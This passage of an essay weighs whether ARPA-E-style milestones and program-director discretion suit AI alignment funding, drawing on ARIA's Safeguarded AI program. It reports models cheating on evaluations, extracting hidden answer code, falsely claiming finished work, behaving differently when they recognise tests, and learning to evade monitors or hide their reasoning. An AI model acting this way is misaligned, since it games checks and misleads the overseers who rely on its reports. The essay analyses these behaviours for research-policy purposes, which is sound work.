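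Theory and new concepts may matter most before any milestone can be written. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues built AI agents that study how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, and report that the agents outperform human researchers. The problem suits automation because researchers can withhold known answers during training, then use them to measure how much of the strong model's ability the weak supervisor brings out. But someone first had to think of using this setup to represent the supervision of superhuman AI. Bowkis and colleagues list both that idea and its standard measure as examples of the fuzzy work that AI agents might do later. Both date from 2023, so a milestone set in 2022 could not have used the measure.

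### Why a battery cell does not adapt to its test

Under Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. Any score reflects some things people want and some they don't care about. People working to raise the score, including battery teams, will raise both and will favor whichever is easier to raise.

A battery cell holds the same charge on a test bench as it does in a car under the same conditions, but training changes an AI model in response to its score. If telling evaluators what they want to hear raises the score, training strengthens that habit, even if nobody intended it. A finished model can also behave differently when something in its situation resembles a test. Volkswagen's diesel cars did this until 2015, with software that detected emissions tests and reduced exhaust pollution only during them. Engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a model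 could learn similar behavior without anyone planning it.

Models do often recognize tests. In September 2025, Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for deception, reported with OpenAI that the rate of recognition had risen from 2 percent to 20.6 percent over one experimental training run. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, later found that six OpenAI models all responded worse to warnings in a safety test than in similar situations in real use, although one might expect recognition to make test scores too flattering.

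Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports a gap between test and real use of 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models' written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 57.0 to 83.7 percent of test cases, depending on the model, compared with 4.6 to 23.5 percent in real use.

What a model took the test to be about seems to have mattered more than whether it noticed the test.

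| The model's guess about the purpose of the test | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Respecting warnings (correct) | 61.3% |
| Resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material (the opposite) | 22.8% |
| All attempts | 46.1% |

A model that suspects a planted warning is a trick may ignore it to pass the evaluation. Hsu and Arnesen tested this explanation. Telling the models that they were in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling them its purpose substantially raised their success rate if the stated purpose was correct and substantially lowered it if the stated purpose was wrong.

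A team could therefore progress toward a milestone on this test without making the model safer. If every attempt had included a correct guess about the purpose, with the same 61.3 percent success rate, the overall score would have risen by about 15 points. A strict pass mark could also lead a program director to stop a team whose model behaves well in real use. The test still has some value, because OpenAI found that models with better scores tended to do better in real use. It seems safer to use the test for comparing two models than for setting a fixed threshold, but even the comparison is uncertain, because the finding covers only six models and the test cases only approximately matched real ones.

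### One model, three results

The scoring rule can change a result as much as the model's behavior does. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

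| How METR counted the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and METR did not consider any of them a robust measurement. Time horizon measures ability, not alignment, but a team working to reduce cheating would also have to decide what to count. If the program director has to decide this after seeing the results, little has been agreed in advance by writing the milestone.

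Difficult targets make the problem worse. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 percent of samples. ARPA-E likes milestones that are barely achievable. If AI agents do some of the research and a target turns out to be impossible, they could report a false success where a human team would more likely have reported a miss.

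METR also found the visible misbehavior partly reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would notice worse problems. METR would worry more if a later model showed much less misbehavior, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of its tasks and monitors catch 90 percent of these cases, so the recorded rate is 9 percent. If training makes the misbehavior harder to spot but no less frequent, and monitors now catch only 30 percent of cases, the recorded rate drops to 3 percent. A team whose milestone was to halve recorded misbehavior would easily meet it.

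### Scores that rise with general ability

A safety score can also improve because models are becoming more capable in general. *Safetywashing* (2024) analyzed safety benchmarks across dozens of models and found that scores on many of the benchmarks were highly correlated with general ability and with the amount of computing used in training. A developer could therefore present an ordinary improvement in ability as progress on safety, the practice the title refers to.

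To see the effect on a milestone, suppose that across existing models a safety score rises by half a point for every point on a general ability test. A team starts with a model that scores 60 on ability and 50 on safety. Two years later it uses a newer model that scores 80 and 62. The gain in ability alone would predict a safety score of

50 + 0.5 × (80 − 60) = 60,

so only 2 of the 12 points could be the team's own achievement. ARPA-E's battery programs had a similar problem when ordinary lithium-ion cells became cheaper without them.

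Such benchmarks are still useful despite the correlation, because a more capable model may really make fewer false claims, and users benefit whatever the cause. But a funder of alignment research wants to know how much of the improvement came from the work it funded. Chen and colleagues helped isolate this by comparing each small model with itself before and after training. A milestone can similarly require a fixed starting model, or count only the improvement beyond what the model's general ability would predict.

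### What could make these milestones more reliable

**Hidden tests.** The simplest protection is to grade a team on a test it hasn't seen, but the test is no longer independent once the team uses its results to choose methods. Chen and colleagues used theirs to choose among the leading methods, then treated Petri as the final test. OpenAI also warns that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. A three-year project should therefore not commit to a fixed set of questions at the start. The agreement could instead specify who will write the final test, from what material and by what rules. Recent incidents from real use would be good material, since the team couldn't have trained on them.

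**Independent graders.** In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will assess, among other things, whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers' safeguards, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a blog post by thezvi, reports that OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. thezvi argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. A public funder could make the grader more independent by paying it directly and settling the right to publish before making the award.

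An outside grader also helps keep the model's reasoning honest. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports a proposed rule that the automated graders used in training should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning. A model penalized for its reasoning could learn to hide its intentions and still carry them out. The same risk arises if a team trains its model against whatever the milestone's grader looks at.

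A milestone can also require a team to answer a question by a certain date, whatever the answer is. Hsu and Arnesen's study would have suited this kind of milestone, which could have been to measure the gap between test and real use in six models and find out by experiment whether the models' beliefs about the test contribute to it. The result surprised OpenAI, but it would have met the milestone as fully as the expected one. A good next question is whether Chen and colleagues' improvements survive another month of training on unrelated tasks, which is the main thing their study left out.

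Such milestones remove much of the reason to cheat, because no particular answer is worth more to the team. They also suit interpretability and theory, where a well-explained failure may be the most useful result. But a team can propose a question that is easy to answer and not worth asking. Judging a question's importance is less clear-cut than checking whether the team answered it. The program director has to make that judgment when agreeing to the milestone, because no later measurement will reveal a mistake.

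A funder might also replace separate scores with one overall argument, called a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The practice comes from industries where accidents can kill people. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power. By November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage. The review works much like a go/no-go milestone, except that reviewers judge all the evidence together.

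A safety case makes it harder to succeed by raising a single number, but its authors have to combine evidence correctly. Bowkis and colleagues regard this as one of the most dangerous steps. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a model is secretly working against its developers. A safe model always passes a certain kind of test, and a dangerous one passes 30 percent of the time. If the model passes three such tests and their errors are independent, the chance that it is dangerous falls to

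0.2 × 0.3³ ÷ (0.2 × 0.3³ + 0.8) ≈ 0.7 percent.

But if a dangerous model passes all three tests for the same reason, perhaps because it recognizes them all, the second and third tests add nothing. The chance is then

0.2 × 0.3 ÷ (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8) ≈ 7 percent,

or about ten times as high, although every individual result is correct.

Researchers could measure how often the tests fail together, so that measurement could have its own milestone. One team could plant flaws in 50 models, and another could run all three tests on each model and count how many models pass every one. If each test misses 30 percent of the flawed models and the misses are independent, one or two models should pass all three. If the tests always miss the same models, about 15 should. The experiment would still depend on planted flaws resembling natural ones, but even a rough result would show whether a safety case has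 three pieces of evidence or only one.

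## Would discretion and tolerance of failure suit alignment research

Somebody has to choose among these milestones and decide what happens when a team misses one. At ARPA-E this is mostly the program director's job. A program director has a similar job in AI safety at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which Adam Russell's essay in Issues in Science and Technology lists among the agencies that followed DARPA. ARIA's Safeguarded AI program has a £59 million budget and has been running since mid-2024. Since then, ARIA has replaced the program's main goal, canceled an £18 million grant shortly before applications closed, and changed the program's director.

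### How ARIA's Safeguarded AI program changed course

The program began as a theory of its first director, David Dalrymple, a software engineer who had spent years working out how mathematics could make AI trustworthy. In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) objected that safety tests cover a finite set of questions, so a model that passes them may still misbehave when a user asks something else. He proposed a "gatekeeper", a system that lets an AI act only within limits it can prove safe.

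To build a gatekeeper for an electricity grid, AI systems would first help engineers write a mathematical model of the grid and set a maximum probability of harm. Another AI system would search for a proof that the grid's controller keeps the probability of harm below that maximum, and a simple program would check the proof. Developers would train the controller, a neural network, to be easy to verify.

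Dalrymple divided the work into three technical areas and gave each one a common objection to disprove.

| Technical area | Objection | What would disprove it |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding | Nobody can formally specify what it means to be safe in the real world | A tool that lets experts who are not mathematicians write such specifications |
| Machine learning | An AI system that provably meets a specification would not be competitive | A controller that, in simulation, has verified safety limits and still beats uncertified ones |
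| Applications | Nobody would use such a system | An organization that runs one in practice |

These aims are less exact than a battery price, but they still describe what success would look like. Dalrymple also planned to judge some kinds of work more strictly than others. He expected theorists to change problems every quarter or even every month, and planned to judge them partly by how much other teams built on their results and partly by subjective review. Software developers would have to meet written requirements. The applications teams would write the benchmarks for the machine-learning team, so that it would not grade itself.

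ARIA opened the first funding call with £3.5 million (ARIA, 2024). A later call offered £14.2 million for software tools (Innovate UK Business Connect, *ARIA*, 2025). ARIA selected nine teams in the applications area (University of Oxford, *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*, 2025).

The machine-learning area was to be the program's largest single investment. ARIA (2025) offered £18 million, about 30 percent of the program's budget, to one organization, with a deadline of October 1, 2025. ARIA had already paid a handful of teams to prepare proposals for three and a half months. Shortly before the deadline, Dalrymple told two colleagues that he would probably select nobody. The last four or five leading AI models had all been more capable than he expected, and he now thought ordinary models would soon acquire most of the skills the grant was supposed to develop.

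In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple writes that it had not occurred to him that he could stop the competition so late. ARIA's chief technology officer suggested it, Dalrymple quickly agreed, and the chief executive approved it in a call. This is only one case, but it fits the worry that program directors are slow to stop what they have started, and it suggests that a colleague less attached to the plan can help. Stopping the competition was easier than ending a project, because ARIA had not yet promised the money to anyone.

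ARIA then canceled the second round of the applications area. The program's web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, explains that rapid progress had falsified one of the program's hypotheses, which was that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. The existing applications teams could finish their projects, and ARIA considered extending a few that had done exceptionally well.

Nora Ammann, who had helped run the program since before its launch, succeeded Dalrymple, who became an adviser. *Safeguarded AI*, her revised plan of May 2026, moves the £18 million to open-source tools that let AI agents write and check proofs. Dalrymple had hoped to convince the world that provably safe AI could arrive within 15 years and offer more than 5 percent of the value of unconstrained AI, which might persuade rival developers to wait for it. Ammann's second reason for the change is that she now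 considers a timely international agreement to wait less likely. The program instead aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and ends in late 2027.

ARIA has been unusually open about which of its assumptions proved wrong, but this does not show whether a gatekeeper would work. ARIA changed its plan because other people's models had improved faster than expected, before it had paid anyone to do the machine-learning research.

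### Eight-week targets

ARIA's selection rules resemble ARPA-E's. Internal and external reviewers assess each proposal, but their views are advisory. The program director chooses a set of projects that work well together and has to justify the choices internally. ARIA's *Applicant guidance* says the agency expects proposals to "spike", meaning they may be excellent on some criteria and weak on others.

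The program's new cybersecurity projects differ more from ARPA-E's practice. The call for proposals, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), offered £20 million for teams that use AI to write security software and prove that it meets a specification. By November 2026 ARIA was funding eight such projects with £22 million. In each eight-week cycle, a team spends six weeks building and verifying a component, a separate "red team" spends a week trying to break it, and in the last week the team reviews the attacks and agrees on the next target with ARIA.

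The short cycles let ARIA raise its targets as AI improves. Formal proofs used to be slow to write. The developers of seL4, a small operating-system core, needed about 27 person-years to verify 9,300 lines of code. ARIA's call cites a recent benchmark in which ordinary AI models wrote verified programs for 27 to 82 percent of the tasks, depending on the programming language. Nobody could confidently set a target for 2027 from those figures, so ARIA asks for a series of increasingly difficult targets. For example, a team could start with the part of a remote-login server that reads incoming messages and aim for the entire server later.

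This also makes failure cheaper. If a £3 million project runs for seven cycles, a failed cycle uses about £430,000 and two months. An ARPA-E project typically reaches its first go/no-go milestone early in its second year, by which time it may have spent a third of its money.

Teams must publish their specifications and proofs, and the red team must document every attack. If ARIA also publishes the red team's reports, outsiders will be able to see what failed and why, which ARPA-E's public records do not show.

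### How other AI safety funders decide

Other funders of AI safety research use some of the same methods. The UK's AI Security Institute started the Alignment Project in July 2025 with more than £15 million for grants of £50,000 to £1 million. The institute's researchers set out the questions they want answered, much as an ARPA-E program director does, and outside experts help assess the applications. Ending grants this small halfway through would save little, so the institute's choice of questions and teams matters more than its power to stop projects.

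DARPA's GARD program, which began around 2020, was closer to ARPA-E. A program manager chose teams to defend machine-learning systems against inputs designed to fool them, and a separate group tested the defenses. DARPA usually divides its programs into phases and can decline to fund a team's next phase, for example after a missed milestone.

Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder called Open Philanthropy until 2025, relies mainly on its own staff, who investigate possible grants, consult outside experts if they want to, and recommend decisions to senior colleagues. The organization has long defended "hits-based giving", which accepts many failures in return for a few large successes. A disappointing result usually matters when the grantee asks for more money, rather than at a fixed technical milestone.

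The Survival and Flourishing Fund's procedure lets a single champion influence which organizations get funded. Several recommenders each estimate the value of giving an organization more money. A computer simulation then has them take turns allocating the budget according to their estimates, and the donors make the final decisions. Suppose three recommenders, each controlling $1 million, rate organization A at 9, 2 and 2, and organization B at 5, 5 and 5. B has the higher average, but the first recommender can still give A $1 million. Most of the fund's grants support whole organizations, so grantees usually have no technical milestones to meet.

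These four funders show that discretion is workable in AI safety. But none of them appears to publish a regular account of which projects failed and why, so there is little evidence on whether discretion leads to better research than following reviewers' scores.

### Does disagreement among experts justify discretion?

People usually argue for discretion on the grounds that alignment researchers disagree about which approaches matter. Dalrymple thinks existing safety techniques cannot be relied on even in combination, while many companies depend on them. He also acknowledged that people commonly consider quantitative safety guarantees impossible or impractical. A panel that averaged its scores might well have rejected his program.

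But disagreement shows only that some experts are wrong. A champion's enthusiasm is useful evidence if valuable ideas attract champions more often than worthless ones do. Suppose 5 percent of proposals are valuable, and half of these have a champion among the reviewers. If only 10 percent of the other proposals have one, the chance that a proposal with a champion is valuable is

0.05 × 0.5 ÷ (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 21 percent.

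If 40 percent of the other proposals have a champion, the chance is about 6 percent, barely higher than for a proposal picked at random.

The second case may be common in alignment research. Several approaches have committed supporters, so almost any proposal could find a champion if the right person reviewed it. A battery expert may also be biased toward a familiar chemistry, but tests eventually show whether it works. Someone who believes in a theory about future AI systems can go much longer without being proved wrong.

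A program director therefore needs to know why a reviewer is enthusiastic. If a reviewer says that a proof removes an assumption that blocked earlier work, other experts can check that, even if they dislike the approach. From a comment like "This is the only research direction that matters," the director mostly learns which approach the reviewer favors.

Discretion also makes it easier for one theory to dominate. ARPA-E has about 15 program directors, so a director with a mistaken theory controls only a small part of its budget. A new alignment funder might have only one director, who would allocate the whole budget according to one theory. ARIA limited this risk by publishing Dalrymple's plan and asking for criticism. After critics questioned whether anyone would use the results, he moved the first applications call from last place to second. Criticism can improve a plan, but it doesn't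 fund rival approaches. A funder that wants several approaches should have at least two or three directors who disagree, each with a separate budget.

### Would qualified and independent people take the job?

ARIA has found two directors for Safeguarded AI. Dalrymple had been a senior engineer at Twitter and had helped invent a cryptocurrency. That breadth probably fits Russell's prediction that ARPAs do better with people who cross between fields than with established experts, who may overestimate how far their knowledge extends. Ammann knew the program thoroughly, which made the handover easier, but she is less likely than an outsider to question its original assumptions. Two appointments are too few to show that a larger funder could fill ten such posts.

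Pay is the most obvious obstacle, since leading AI companies can offer researchers far more than governments normally do. But even a high salary would be small compared with the budget a director controls. If a director of a £59 million program earned £1 million a year for three years, the salary would take about 5 percent of the budget. It would be worth paying if a better director made the rest of the money slightly more than 5 percent more productive. The difficulty is political, because voters and colleagues would see the salary long before anyone could see better research. Whatever the salary, the field would also lose the research that the director would otherwise have done.

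A program director must also be independent of the AI companies, which is harder to arrange. At ARPA-E, short terms are supposed to encourage boldness because directors have no career at the agency to protect. In AI safety, a director's next employer may be a company whose research the director has just funded or rejected. The companies also control access to the most advanced models, so if a director offends one, the funded teams may lose access they need. Russell warns that powerful supporters can gradually take away an ARPA's freedom to make unpopular decisions.

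Private funders have similar ties. Jaan Tallinn, the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune supports Coefficient Giving, were both early investors in Anthropic. Anthropic was also an original backer of the Alignment Project. These ties leave a researcher whose results would embarrass a company with fewer clearly independent places to apply. They don't show that any particular grant was biased, and they may even have helped the funders understand the technology.

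ARIA's remedy is strict recusal. Under the rules in ARIA (2024), a program director with a real or perceived conflict cannot see the proposal, and an alternate director leads its evaluation. This works well when conflicts are rare. But suppose a program receives 40 proposals and the director has close ties to 12 of the teams. The director can compare only 28 proposals, and the alternate, who may specialize in an unrelated field such as robotics or plants, has to judge the other 12. Nobody with the right expertise can then choose the best combination from all 40, which is the main purpose of discretion.

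Relaxing the rules would bring back the risk of favoritism. It might be better to hire two alignment directors with different professional ties and let each decide on proposals where the other has a conflict of interest. A third expert, perhaps from a neighboring field such as computer security, could compare the projects the two directors prefer. Directors could also agree not to hold shares in AI companies and to wait a year before joining one, although this would make them even harder to recruit.

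### Is a failed project cheap and informative?

A failed alignment project can cost far less than the AI systems it concerns. A £1 million grant may pay for a small team for two years. If the team's theory turns out to be wrong, the funder loses the money, but the team can publish a counterexample that saves other people time.

Not every failure is informative, however. Outsiders learned something about the pace of AI progress from ARIA's decision to cancel its machine-learning grant, but nothing about the research the grant would have funded. If ARIA had instead paid a team to train a verifiable controller, and every controller the team could verify had performed much worse than ordinary ones, that would have been evidence for the second objection in Dalrymple's table. By stopping early, ARIA saved the £18 million for something it considered more useful but gave up the chance to test that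 objection.

A project can also fail because the team was slow, lost its access to a model or ran out of computing power. Such failures are weak evidence about the idea itself. The conditions for an intelligible failure, discussed earlier, matter more in alignment research than in battery research because alignment researchers have fewer independent measurements for working out what went wrong.

A project can also do harm beyond losing its budget if its results are dangerous. Dalrymple expected the machine-learning research to make AI easier to misuse if it succeeded, so he wanted the team to work in a secure facility. He also wanted a board, whose only job would be weighing benefits against risks, to decide what the team could publish. A funder that tolerates technical failure may still have to be strict about security from the start.

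A false success can do more damage than an honestly reported failure. If a team wrongly reports that its method stops a model from deceiving users, a company may rely on the method and reduce other precautions. Funders should therefore be more forgiving of disappointing results than of exaggerated ones, and should pay someone else to check the best-looking results. ARIA's red team does this for software. For research on deception, another group could try to break the method before the funder counts the project as a success.

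### Three years may be too long

ARPA-E's timetable would suit much of alignment research poorly. A program director may spend 18 months designing a program and then fund three-year projects. Dalrymple published his plan in February 2024, and by the autumn of 2025 he considered one of its three technical areas obsolete.

A milestone about today's models may be trivial or irrelevant after three years but still make sense after eight weeks. Suppose the length of task AI models can complete doubles every four months. Over a three-year project, it would double nine times, so models at the end could complete tasks about 500 times longer than at the beginning. Over an eight-week cycle, it would increase by only about 40 percent.

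However, short cycles favor work that produces results in eight weeks. Dalrymple preferred information technology partly because its feedback is much faster, and a computer can check a software proof immediately. Research on how people could supervise an AI system more capable than themselves may go on for years before anyone knows whether it is on the right track. If every team had to show progress in two months, theorists would probably choose smaller questions.

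ARIA's program may already have drifted this way. It originally aimed to make powerful AI itself safe to use. Its current projects mostly aim to make other software secure, although they could also be used to contain AI agents. Ammann writes that how much AI can help the program still depends on how aligned and reliable AI systems are, and lists as an open question whether to assume that leading models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030. The program has become easier to manage, but it depends more on other people solving the alignment problem.

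This is a sensible choice for one program, since better security is valuable by itself, but it would be bad for a whole field. A funder could avoid it by fixing the question for three years and letting the team change the models, methods and tests. A theorist could study how to supervise stronger systems throughout, while an experimental team updates its test every few months. The program director would then review whether the question is still worth asking, as well as whether the last result arrived on time.

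### Which parts of the field fit the ARPA model

Azoulay and colleagues give three conditions for a field to suit the ARPA model. The first, a mission with measurable goals, holds only for the parts of alignment research that can have usable milestones.

The next condition is how developed the technology is. Technologies often follow an S-shaped curve, in which early research brings slow progress, then each extra dollar achieves more, and finally the gains shrink. Azoulay and colleagues think the model works best near the beginning of the curve, when a technology exists but few people have explored it and it has plenty of room to improve. The model suits neither basic research without a practical aim nor small improvements to an established product.

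Much of alignment research is young enough to suit ARPA-E's approach, but at the beginning of an S-curve, progress is slow for both promising ideas and dead ends. Battery researchers can partly tell the two apart by using physics to estimate how much energy a new chemistry could eventually store. Alignment researchers usually have no such upper limit to calculate, so a program director has less reason to expect a slow project to succeed with more time, and also less reason to end it.

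The last condition is that markets fail to develop the technology. AI companies already have commercial reasons to stop their models from insulting customers or inventing facts. A public funder adds more by supporting work whose benefits a company cannot keep, or whose results might delay a product. Independent audits are one example, since a company gains little from paying someone to find reasons not to release its model. Theory about much more capable AI systems may be neglected too, but if nobody can connect it to a practical test, an ordinary research grant or a long fellowship would suit it better than an ARPA program.

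The case for an ARPA-style program is strongest for auditing, verified software and experiments on known failures. But outside reviewers can also judge proposals in these areas fairly well, which reduces the advantage of discretion. A director's judgment would be most valuable for work that is harder to measure, where it is also hardest to check. A funder could let directors choose bold theoretical projects but keep those grants small until independent experts find the results useful.

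### A failed project and a failed safeguard

Tolerance of failure makes sense in research because one success can outweigh many failures. As in the SWITCHES example, many independent attempts make at least one success likely. If 20 projects each have a 10 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 88 percent.

Suppose a company relies on 20 separate safeguards, each protecting a different system and each with a 10 percent chance of serious failure. By the same calculation, the chance that at least one fails is 88 percent. The funder in the first case can ignore the 18 or so projects that failed and use whatever succeeded, but the company's working safeguards do nothing for the people harmed when another one fails. ARIA's call describes the same imbalance in cybersecurity, where a defender has to protect every entry point and an attacker needs only one.

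One of ARIA's projects illustrates the difference. If the red team breaks a team's software in the seventh week of a cycle, the team loses a few weeks' work and learns about a flaw. If nobody finds that flaw until the software is protecting millions of phones, it harms people who never agreed to take part in an experiment.

A week without a successful attack is also limited evidence that the software is safe to use. The proof covers only what is in the specification, and ARIA's call leaves out attacks that trick employees, exploit wrong settings or corrupt a supplier's software. The call cites an estimate that the attacks it does cover account for 30 to 40 percent of the cost of cybercrime, so even a perfect proof could leave more than half of that cost in place.

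The person who funds a project should not also decide whether its result is safe to deploy. A program director who has defended an unpopular idea for three years will want it to succeed, and ARIA adds to the pressure by judging teams partly on whether anyone adopts their software. Under Dalrymple's original plan, the people affected would make the deployment decision. Social scientists would develop ways for them to agree on acceptable risks, and they would then use the proven safety limits to decide whether to deploy.

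The two decisions also need different defaults. A program director can reasonably give a research team another few months after it misses a milestone for reasons nobody understands, because the funder risks only money and time. But if a safeguard fails a test and nobody knows why, the company should keep the AI system out of use until someone can explain the failure.
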